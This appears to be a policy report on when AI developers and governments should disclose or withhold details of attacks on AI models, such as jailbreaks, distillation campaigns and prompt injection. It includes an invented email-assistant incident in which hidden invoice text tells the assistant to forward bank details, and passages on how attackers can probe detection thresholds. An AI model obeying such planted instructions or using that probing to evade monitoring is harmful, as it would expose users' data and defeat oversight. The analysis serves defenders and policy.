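The best delay depends heavily on the harm done by each day of silence. If that harm falls from 1 to 0.2 a day, the best delay doubles to 64 days, which happens to be how long OpenAI waited after stopping the July campaign. If it rises to 5, the company should publish immediately. A company that has already warned everyone at risk can therefore justify a longer delay than one that has told nobody.

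A slower fix does not always justify a longer wait. With C at 100 and s at 1, the best delay peaks at about 37 days when τ is 37, then shrinks as τ grows further. When τ reaches 100, waiting reduces the danger so slowly that the company should publish at once. If Anthropic's reduction of 90 to 99% had happened smoothly over those 231 days, τ would be between 50 and 100 days, and the best delay would be between zero and 35 days. Harvested data is only a rough stand-in for copycat harm, but the calculation suggests that an unfinished fix is a weak reason for an open-ended embargo.

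Never publishing does harm equal to sH, where H is the number of days until others reveal the technique, which they might rediscover independently. By this measure, never publishing does less harm than the best delay if H is less than about 52 days. But sH leaves out the harm from copycats who would learn the technique when others publish it. If outsiders reveal it on day 13, the harm from silence is 13 by then, and copycats would add about 52, for a total of 65.

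Once that harm is included, never publishing is better than publishing on the best day only if the technique stays secret until it stops being useful, perhaps because the company retires the model, and silence causes less than 52 in harm in the meantime. If others reveal the technique first, never publishing can at most tie. An opponent of publication could also object that the formula leaves out what attackers learn about the company's detection methods, a harm that might not shrink as the fix progresses.

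### Proposals for a limited embargo

Several groups have designed systems for delayed disclosure in AI, but mostly for something other than attacks that a developer detects.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of this idea for AI abilities that could endanger the public, such as skill at designing weapons. Whoever found such an ability would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to "defenders", including agencies and other AI companies, to give them as much time as possible before the public heard.

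In a hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The government verifies the finding and uses the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later, a rival state builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. O'Brien and colleagues expected developers themselves to report, which is unusual among these proposals. However, the reports would describe a model's capabilities rather than attempts to manipulate it.

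In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports from users and outside researchers year-round. It would grade each report on a common scale, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the developers "reasonable time to fix" the problem, though the proposal doesn't set a number of days. After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how long each model's fixes took.

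Their precedent is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws in roughly this way since 1988. Part of the groundwork for an AI equivalent already exists. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a shared severity scale for jailbreaks that considers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Anthropic also runs a programme for reporting cyber-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anyone can report one without signing a secrecy agreement. They can also warn other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

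Companies told of a problem at the same time don't publish at the same time unless someone sets a date. A comparable case involved no attacker. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four disclosed this separately over seven weeks, with Google last. The first company to publish may take most of the criticism, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

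FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built, deals with an earlier step, the initial report. A person who finds a flaw fills in one form, and the software turns it into a standard report that the person can send to many developers, security agencies and public databases. Only six fields are compulsory. The researchers developed the tool with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has no embargo or publication function, so the timing of publication depends on the reporter and the recipients.

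The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. None of them covers whether anyone has tried to exploit the flaw, so a foiled attack could look the same as a purely theoretical weakness, at least at this stage of the form.

| Proposal or policy | Who reports | Covers attacks the developer detects? | When the public hears |
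|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Developers, outside testers, governments | No, only dangerous abilities | After defenders have had time to respond |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Users and outside researchers | No, only outsiders' findings | After a limited embargo |
| Longpre and colleagues | Mainly outside researchers and users | Not designed for them | Up to the reporter and recipients |
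| Transluce | Transluce | No, only its own findings | Usually within 60 days |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closest to covering detected attacks in a separate recommendation. They propose that developers routinely share jailbreak data with one another and disclose how much they use the Frontier Model Forum's channel for doing so. The public would then learn how much developers share, but not what the attacks were.

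Extending the clearinghouse to detected attacks would require developers to report on themselves. An outside researcher may submit a jailbreak for money and public credit, but a large AI company has little use for a bounty. Reporting would also start an embargo whose end the company didn't control, possibly while its staff were still trying to identify the attacker.

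## The operational-security case for withholding

A company that is still trying to identify an attacker may have reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to how long a fix takes. Its staff may have spotted the attack through a clue the attacker could easily remove, or heard about it from someone whom publication would expose. People who put operational security first raise eight main objections to publication. Companies and agencies tend to group these as "security reasons", the phrase OpenAI used when it declined to say more about the July campaign, but the objections are meant to protect different things. Some justify a delay, others justify leaving out a name or a number, and very few justify permanent secrecy.

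### Security through obscurity

Computer security has long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system "must not require secrecy", so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Security then depends on a key, which the users can replace if it leaks. The mathematician Claude Shannon later reduced the idea to the maxim "The enemy knows the system being used". Specialists now use "security through obscurity" as a derogatory term for defences that fail once someone learns how they work.

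*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), which applies this tradition to AI, concedes that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work that out. It objects to relying on secrecy, which can give owners a false sense of security and deprives them of outside criticism. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish every detail.

OpenAI's November defences against reasoning theft fit the principle fairly well. The company published an outline of how they work, but an attacker who reads it still has to defeat them. Detection thresholds are different, because knowing the threshold is enough to evade it. If a company bans accounts that send more than 500 requests a day, an attacker who knows this can send 499 and avoid the ban.

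Even if a threshold is a kind of key, which Kerckhoffs would also have kept secret, it is a poor one because attackers can guess roughly where it lies. Users can pick a cryptographic key at random from an enormous range, but a company has to set its threshold high enough to avoid banning honest customers. If attackers knew only that the limit was between 1 and 1,000 requests, they could run 1,000 accounts, each at a different rate, and infer the limit from which accounts were banned.

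More complicated rules give only limited extra protection. If the alarm goes off only when an account has a particular three of twenty suspicious traits, attackers can set up twenty groups of accounts, each lacking a different trait, and see which groups avoid a ban. The company's main way to slow them down is to make the results harder to interpret, for example by banning accounts weeks later and in batches. Thresholds are therefore an exception to the principle only while attackers can't observe what sets off the alarm.

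### Pits and hidden cameras

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, asked how far Kerckhoffs's principle extends beyond codes. He compared two ways of guarding a house. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first trespasser, but the next one will walk around it. A hidden camera can record the same trespasser every night without being noticed. If the owner publishes a picture, though, trespassers learn that the camera exists and can work out its position from the angle.

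How well a hidden defence works depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each try, and whether they tell one another. If attackers get only one try, learn nothing, or can't communicate, every attack resembles a first attack and the defence keeps working. If they can try repeatedly and share what they learn, the owner needs a defence strong enough to stop people who know all about it. Swire thought firewalls, mass-market software, and encryption needed this kind of defence, and he treated surveillance as an exception because attackers learn so little about it. A defender can also keep changing the hidden defences so that what attackers learned earlier is useless.

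In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Revealing the position of a minefield helps attackers and hardly anyone else, so military secrecy makes sense there. Openness makes more sense when attackers already know about a flaw and thousands of users could fix it. Sometimes disclosure helps both sides a lot. For example, one company's warning could let others block a live attack but also let the attacker adapt. Swire called this the "information sharing" case, and many attempts to manipulate AI systems fall into it.

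Critics found Swire's model too simple. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), published on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack argued that defenders have trouble estimating how much attackers learn and make bad decisions when they guess too low. Swire agreed that this was difficult but maintained that surveillance was the clear case for secrecy. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Aitel objected that "attack" has two meanings. Someone looking for flaws in a program normally studies a copy on their own machine, as many times as they like, long before attacking anyone. Aitel noted that web applications are one of the few exceptions because they run on someone else's machine.

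### A service that answers millions of requests

Like Aitel's web applications, a commercial AI model usually runs on the provider's computers, so an attacker's practice attempts can leave a record. This gives the provider an advantage that makers of boxed software never had, but attackers can get around it by practising on a downloadable model and hoping the technique transfers.

Swire's three factors favor secrecy more for some parts of such a service than for others. A jailbreaker can try thousands of wordings for almost nothing, see at once whether the model complied, and post the successful wording online. Attackers therefore soon learn to get around a filter on prompts, and hiding its design gains little. Account monitoring is harder for them to detect. The operators of the July campaign could not have learned from the model's answers whether OpenAI was linking their accounts. They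 would have found out when OpenAI banned the accounts, and even then they probably would not have known which link had given them away.

The other two factors favour distillers. Just Security reports that other accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned within hours of the bans, so the operators could keep trying. An organisation running thousands of accounts can also combine what it learns from each. Secrecy about detection therefore depends almost entirely on how little the operators learn from each ban, which Shostack thought defenders would misjudge.

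### Signals and sources

A company that explains how it caught one attacker shows the next one what to change. Supporters of withholding want to keep detectors effective for longer, so that the company has a better chance of noticing the next campaign.

American security agencies evidently think the general signals can be public. In their September advisory, which they marked for unlimited distribution, NSA, CISA and FBI told AI companies to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. A professional distiller could have guessed these signals, but a small company's security team might not have thought of them. For conventional hacking, NSA and its partners went further and published indicators of compromise for activity known as QTFY. Attackers can replace their tools, but that takes effort, and victims can use the indicators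 to find past break-ins.

The agencies' example answers the objection for general kinds of signal, but not for exact thresholds or covert countermeasures. The same advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, making the stolen material less valuable. If a company published the date it began altering responses, the attacker could discard everything collected afterwards and keep the rest. That date could stay sensitive for years, as long as anyone was still training on the data.

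The objection therefore supports withholding certain details while a detector or countermeasure is still useful, but not hiding the campaign. Even with this limited secrecy, a customer whom the company wrongly suspects might receive worse answers without ever finding out. The company could publish its general policy on giving suspected attackers worse answers, along with its estimated error rate, without revealing when it did this to a particular attacker.

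The case for secrecy is stronger for sources. A report might contain a fact that only one informant knew, or that an agency could have learned only by intercepting a particular channel. Publishing that fact can endanger the informant or close the channel, and it may discourage others from coming forward. Companies that pass on attack reports are sources too. In testimony published by the Heritage Foundation as *Cybersecurity Information Sharing and the Freedom of Information Act*, the witness argued that private firms wouldn't share essential information while they feared its disclosure, and asked for a blanket exemption from freedom-of-information law. Swire's 2001 draft had criticised an earlier bill of this kind for giving suppliers of weak security too little reason to improve.

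An organisation can often publish information without revealing its source. In the First World War, British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain wanted Americans to see it without Germany realising that its codes had been broken, so it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. An AI company shouldn't invent a story for its customers, but it can often confirm a tip from its own logs and publish only what the logs show.

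This fails when the fact itself points to one person, because no software fix will make that person safe. Protecting a source is the clearest reason for permanent secrecy, but it justifies withholding only the source's identity and any facts that reveal it. It is largely irrelevant when a company caught the attempt through its own monitoring.

### Investigations and copycats

An early announcement can alert suspects, who may then delete evidence, abandon accounts and stop talking to one another. Investigators want time to find the rest of the operation, so they have a good case for withholding disclosure until it is contained. Publishing on 24 July, for example, would have alerted the operators to OpenAI's monitoring four days before the company shut them down.

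A mass ban tells suspects that the company has detected them, but withholding publication may still hide which people it has identified and which accounts it has deliberately left open. The operational-security objection supports a delay, but a shorter one than investigators may ask for. The delay shouldn't become permanent by default just because the suspects live in a country that will never arrest them. To extend it in such a case, investigators should be able to name a specific step that publication would spoil, such as a search or an interview.

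Copycats are a danger even when the original attackers have nothing left to learn from disclosure, though they may not appear at once. Swire found from interviews with security experts that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who followed others' instructions and got stuck when a step failed. He concluded that a defender often had time to prepare a patch before announcing the problem. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* also offers some statistical support for caution, finding that attackers moved faster to exploit software flaws after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

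Jailbreaks may be worse in this respect, because people can often use them without understanding why they work. A person can paste in a paragraph of ordinary English and, if it fails, ask another chatbot to reword it. But withholding a technique prevents little once someone else has published it, as happened with the method used in the July campaign.

The operational-security objection supports delaying disclosure of the general technique until the company has a fix or the technique becomes public anyway. Exact prompts, which other defenders need less, deserve more caution. If a prompt extracts dangerous information and nobody knows how to block it, withholding the wording indefinitely is reasonable, though the company can still announce that the weakness exists.

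### Confirmation and combination

Attackers don't always know whether an attack worked. Someone who has planted false pages for a model to learn from may not know whether the developer collected them, and a published report could reveal this. Even a count of detected requests can show the attacker how many escaped notice.

Attackers can exploit this deliberately. *Potential attacks*, part of a paper on sharing security alerts, describes a "probe-response" attack, in which the attacker sends a distinctive probe, then looks for it in the published alerts to learn whether a particular defender noticed. Hashing, which replaces an address with a scrambled code, stops a curious reader from recognising the address. It may not stop the attacker, who can hash their own address and look for a match. The publisher also can't recall an alert once other people have copied it.

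This objection has little force for many attacks on AI, because attackers can see the result in the model's output. A jailbreaker can read the answer, and the operators in July could see whether they had received any reasoning. The objection is much stronger for data poisoning, and for prompt injections whose effects only the victim sees. For example, a job candidate who hides text in a CV doesn't see the recruiter's rankings.

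A company can deal with most of the problem by rounding counts, giving broad dates and leaving out whether a particular probe succeeded. Delay helps only if the attacker no longer cares whether the probe worked by the time the report appears. The company also needs to apply the same disclosure rule to failed and successful attempts. If it reports every failed attempt and no successful ones, an attacker can treat silence as confirmation of success.

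Intelligence agencies have a related worry, often called the mosaic theory, that an adversary may combine individually harmless facts into a damaging picture. For example, a company might publish the size of every distillation campaign it stops. No single figure reveals much, but if none of thirty reports describes a campaign with fewer than 200 accounts, an attacker might reasonably try 150 to avoid detection.

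But this argument could apply to any fact, and outsiders can't test it without seeing the other pieces of information. Swire argued that organisations which don't face market competition, especially government agencies, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. They could easily justify that secrecy by claiming that something unspecified might combine with something else.

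The mosaic argument still deserves to be taken seriously when the person raising it can describe the specific combination, even if only to a reviewer with access to the secret parts. It is then a reason to remove or aggregate details. In the example above, the company could publish an annual total instead of thirty separate figures. Without a specific combination, the argument would justify permanent secrecy about everything, so it shouldn't count for much.

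### Publicity and diplomacy

Some attackers want publicity. Swire wrote of the "hacker glory" that people gain by showing others how to break into a system, and a government might want rivals to see what its hackers can do. Some commentators have suspected that motive in the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. A company that publishes an attempt could reward such attackers and encourage them to try again.

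Silence removes only part of the reward, however, because attackers who want attention can announce the attack themselves. If they exaggerate, the company's account may be the only correction. The company can leave out the group's nickname, slogans and screenshots, and describe the attack as blandly as possible. The objection is a reason to omit those details, and perhaps to delay disclosure briefly if the attacker timed the attack for an election or a product launch. It hardly applies to distillers, who disguise their traffic and don't want publicity.

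Publicly accusing a state or its companies can also invite retaliation, make quiet negotiation harder and commit a government to a response it would rather avoid. When the White House accused Chinese actors of distillation in April, the United States was expected to push for economic concessions and a reset of parts of its relationship with China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies' September advisory named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware. Within a day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations factually and legally groundless, eSecurity Planet reported.

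Most defenders can block a technique without knowing who used it, so a company can publish the method and leave attribution to diplomats. The attacker's name matters more to people considering sanctions or deciding whether to buy the accused company's product. The public also has an interest in knowing what a foreign government has done. Damage to diplomatic relations is therefore a reason to remove the name, or to delay publishing it until after a negotiation, but not to conceal the attack itself. Officials who withhold a name on these grounds should call the reason diplomatic, because publishing the name might not weaken any technical defence.

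### One incident, two reports

Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads its customers' email. It catches attackers hiding instructions in invoices, and its staff write this full report of the invented incident:

> Between 3 and 9 March, attackers sent 460 invoices to customers who use our email assistant. Each invoice contained an instruction, in white text, for the assistant to forward the customer's bank details. We reproduce the wording below. The attack worked on 31 customers. We noticed it because our filter flags any assistant that emails an account number to an address less than 48 hours old. An employee of the attackers' web host then gave us billing records, which led us to a contractor for Country X's security service. The group calls itself Y. Two of its addresses are still active, and we are watching them.

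The company could instead publish a redacted version:

> In early March, attackers sent customers who use our email assistant several hundred invoices with hidden instructions telling the assistant to forward the customer's bank details. Some attempts succeeded, and we have contacted every customer we know to be affected. If your assistant reads invoices, we recommend requiring a person to approve any message that contains bank details. We have withheld the exact wording, our detection method and our findings about who was responsible. We will publish an update by 1 September.

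| Objection | What the full report gives away | Does the redacted report meet the objection? | What the objection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection signals | The 48-hour rule | Yes | Removing details while they remain useful |
| Sources | The web host's employee | Yes | Permanent secrecy about the source |
| Investigation | The watch on two addresses | No, attackers still learn that the company noticed | A delay |
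| Copycats | The exact wording | Partly, the idea of using invoices remains | A delay for the technique, longer secrecy for dangerous prompts |
| Confirmation | The number of attempts found and the number that worked | Mostly, though it confirms some successes | Removing or rounding details |
| Combination | Exact dates and counts | Probably, depending on earlier reports | Removing details that complete a specific picture |
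| Publicity | The group's name | Mostly, though the attack still gets attention | Removing names and slogans |
| Diplomacy | Country X | Yes | Removing or delaying the name |

Editing the disclosure can't resolve the investigators' objection. Even one sentence about hidden instructions in invoices could lead the attackers to abandon the two addresses, so the company has to finish monitoring the addresses before publishing or accept losing them. While it waits, it could privately tell customers to change their settings. Careful editing addresses most of the other objections better than delay does, since the 48-hour rule would be just as useful to an attacker in September as in March.

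Redaction also lets a company hide its own failures. "Some attempts succeeded" could mean 31 affected customers or 310. Schneier's *Faux Disclosure* (2006) contains the complaint that partial disclosure softens the damage to a vendor's image and weakens its incentive to fix the problem. Swire's 2006 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates an organisation's security motive for secrecy from its competitive motive. Here the attackers might learn very little from the exact number of victims, since they received the bank details themselves. If the company withholds that number, it should have to explain which of the eight objections applies.

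## What governments have withheld and released about attacks on AI

Governments can raise any of those eight objections too. They can also force a company to act on a reported weakness without fully explaining the problem, even to the company, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. Three months later, American security agencies took nearly the opposite approach and published a detailed accusation against six Chinese companies.

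### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards mattered because Anthropic considered the underlying model better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

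At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, described running a script that tried the model about once a minute. The first failure came at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

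The government lifted the controls on 30 June. This case is a comparison rather than a direct example of an attack, because the reported jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. It still shows what can happen when officials act on a jailbreak report without disclosing their reasons.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration, along with a report it believed had led to the order. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over findings like this, no leading developer could release a new one.

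The fullest public account of the administration's side was a post on X the next day by David Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when Amodei refused. Sacks considered a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. He presented all this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so even the administration's side reached the public second-hand.

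The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which fits part of Sacks's account. Officials could have described the jailbreak in conversation and then left it out of their letter. The accounts differ mainly on how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker.

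Anthropic gave more detail after the controls ended. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The 12 June statement hadn't mentioned exploit code, perhaps because Anthropic didn't yet know about it. The company said every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the jailbreak added little, but Anthropic stood to benefit from the result, and outsiders would need Amazon's prompts to repeat the test.

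### What the secrecy cost

Anthropic was able to start on a repair despite the vague letter because it had already seen a demonstration. But it had to guess which report had led to the order, and the letter didn't specify what repair would be enough. Over the next two weeks, the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the 18 days it spent obtaining the evidence, training the classifier and negotiating, so outsiders can't tell how much time a more specific letter would have saved.

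Operational security is a weak reason to keep details from the company that has to fix the problem. Officials may have wanted to protect Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. If so, that protection had ended by 14 June. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the Wall Street Journal had by then reported that Amazon's chief executive personally called the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak.

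The public knew much less than Anthropic did. A US official confirmed that the directive existed, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the directive, the reason for it or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a power to "inform" a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers. Secrecy may do little harm when a letter concerns one supplier and one buyer, but Anthropic said this directive affected a product with hundreds of millions of users.

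People guessed at the missing information. SiliconANGLE at first connected the order with a jailbreak that British government researchers had announced. Others suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection.

Semafor, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Officials lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added a new filter to Fable, although that filter would do nothing about stolen access to Mythos. The suspicion may never have been important, or the government may have settled it privately.

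Just Security wanted Commerce to publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would end it, and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. Commerce could have disclosed at least the first two without helping attackers much, since Anthropic had described the general technique within hours of receiving the letter. Foreign users had a particular interest in this information. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, and a European Commission spokesman said such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

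When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He left it to Anthropic to explain what had been wrong and how the company had fixed it.

The episode may also affect later disclosures. Anthropic promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks and to give officials its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. The promise gives officials no right to block a report, but it does give them a chance to ask for a delay or a deletion, and readers may never learn that they asked. Anthropic also called for legislation, saying that government involvement in releases needed a "durable, transparent process".

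### A British announcement on launch day

The British announcement, also by friendly researchers, shows how much a government body can say about a jailbreak. On 9 June, Xander Davies, who leads safeguards testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, posted on X that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within a few hours they had obtained harmful answers to single questions. After two more days they could sometimes get the model to use software tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

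The passages SiliconANGLE quotes from the institute's post describe the effort and the result but include no prompts. Three days later, they helped readers interpret Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The statement was consistent with the post, but less reassuring to anyone who knew how far the British team had got. A drawback of the post was that attackers could learn from it that a skilled team needed only hours for a first success. The post is an example of British practice and doesn't commit the institute to publishing every time, least of all when the jailbreak belongs to a real attacker whom officials are still investigating.

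### From an unnamed accusation to six companies

American officials disclosed much more about distillation than about the Fable jailbreak, though in stages. In the memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. He named no companies, as Even Keel News (2026) noted, although Anthropic had publicly accused three of them two months earlier. Axios reported that the administration planned to share intelligence on the campaigns, including the tactics, with American AI companies.

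Some members of Congress wanted the entities responsible to be named. The bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed a day earlier would create a public list of them and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Kratsios himself accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 earlier in the summer, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

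NSA, CISA and FBI released the joint advisory, AA26-251A, on 8 September, 138 days after the memo. They said its purpose was to alert organisations to the activity and recommend ways to reduce its impact.

| | White House memo, April | Joint advisory, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | Entities "principally based in China" | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI |
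| Scale | Tens of thousands of proxy accounts | Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges |
| Targets | Leading American models | Named models and abilities, company by company |
| Methods | Proxy accounts and jailbreaks | Access routes, resellers, shared subscriptions, extraction of reasoning |
| Detection | Tactics to be shared with AI companies | Patterns of use that any developer can look for |
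| Role of the Chinese government | Not part of the press accounts | "Likely" aware |

The agencies gave details defenders could use. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies matched the tactics to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added four that the catalogue lacked. These included automatically removing identifying information from requests and buying premium subscriptions in bulk to spread the work across them, as StepFun allegedly did with pools of employee accounts. The agencies also accused MiniMax of using prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

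*US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists several warning signs, including accounts that stay busy around the clock, without the idle periods of a human user. Paganini also warns that honest companies with many developers could be flagged for the same signs. Such a company could then receive the covertly altered answers that the agencies recommend giving to suspects. SecureWorld says the alterations include shallower reasoning and changes of style, and that the agencies want AI companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about them.

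They disclosed much less about how they knew. The pages on attribution list the models each company used and the abilities it wanted, but don't explain how investigators established either. For the Chinese government's awareness, SecureWorld found an inference and no direct evidence. Its summary of the advisory also includes the proxy networks and MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model, both of which Anthropic had described in February, so on these points the agencies may not be a second source. (Paganini credits Moonshot with the switch, probably by mistake.)

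The agencies may have had sources to protect, but that doesn't explain the timing. They date the campaigns from late 2024, nearly two years before the advisory, and they said they published it to alert organisations, which would have been just as good a reason in April. They may have needed the summer to confirm the names. Or they may have wanted to publish before the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi planned for later in September, in which case diplomacy encouraged disclosure.

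### Checking the lists against the calendar

Because the agencies named particular models, anyone can compare their lists with release dates, and some of the dates conflict with the agencies' account. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out between August and late September, after the period the agencies gave.

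The original R1 can't have learned from models that didn't exist yet. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions and have the end date wrong. That mistake wouldn't undermine the main accusation, but it is careless in a document that accuses a company by name.

The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data also fits the timeline, but only barely. The public could use Fable from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and by 23 July researchers were already arguing about whether Moonshot had copied American models to make K3. So Moonshot had at most about three and a half weeks of public access, which may have been enough for a company that already had its accounts in place.

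Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Nobody needs false accounts or proxies to use it, so its presence on the list is weak evidence of unauthorised access.

China's public response on 9 September used none of this. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations or smear China, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said the two countries should work together more. Stan observed in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) that the ministry didn't address the allegations against individual companies, the technical account of how requests travelled or the shared subscriptions. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately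 answer a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek could have pointed to the dates without revealing anything about its training. Its silence left the more detailed account largely unanswered, though it isn't an admission.

### Three comparisons that involve no detected attack

Governments have also withheld AI-related information that isn't about attempts to manipulate a model. In August 2026 the Pentagon removed reports on weapons tests, arguing that AI could combine the information in them. This applies the mosaic argument to documents that were already public. Removal wouldn't hinder a rival that had saved copies, but it would make it harder for citizens and independent analysts to learn whether expensive weapons work. Withholding future reports makes more sense, because a rival would need them to complete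 the picture.

The second comparison is a voluntary framework that President Trump called for in June, under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information reported in early November that officials wouldn't release information about it. It is reasonable to hide test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding who runs the tests, which models they apply to, or what happens after a failure. Developers and customers could have used that information during the dispute over Fable.

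The third involves flaws that friendly researchers found with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said that their findings posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to them, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

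Here a delay could protect many people while engineers replace the weak systems. But the NSA both defends American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it could want secrecy for either purpose. How long a delay is justified depends on the purpose, because engineers will eventually finish a repair, while an agency reading someone else's messages has no natural reason to stop.

### Which reasons outsiders could check

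The agencies' reason for publishing the advisory was the easiest to examine. Developers can look for the warning signs in their own logs and judge whether the alert was useful, and readers can find the mistake about DeepSeek by checking a list of release dates. There is no similar way to test the statement that Beijing was "likely" aware.

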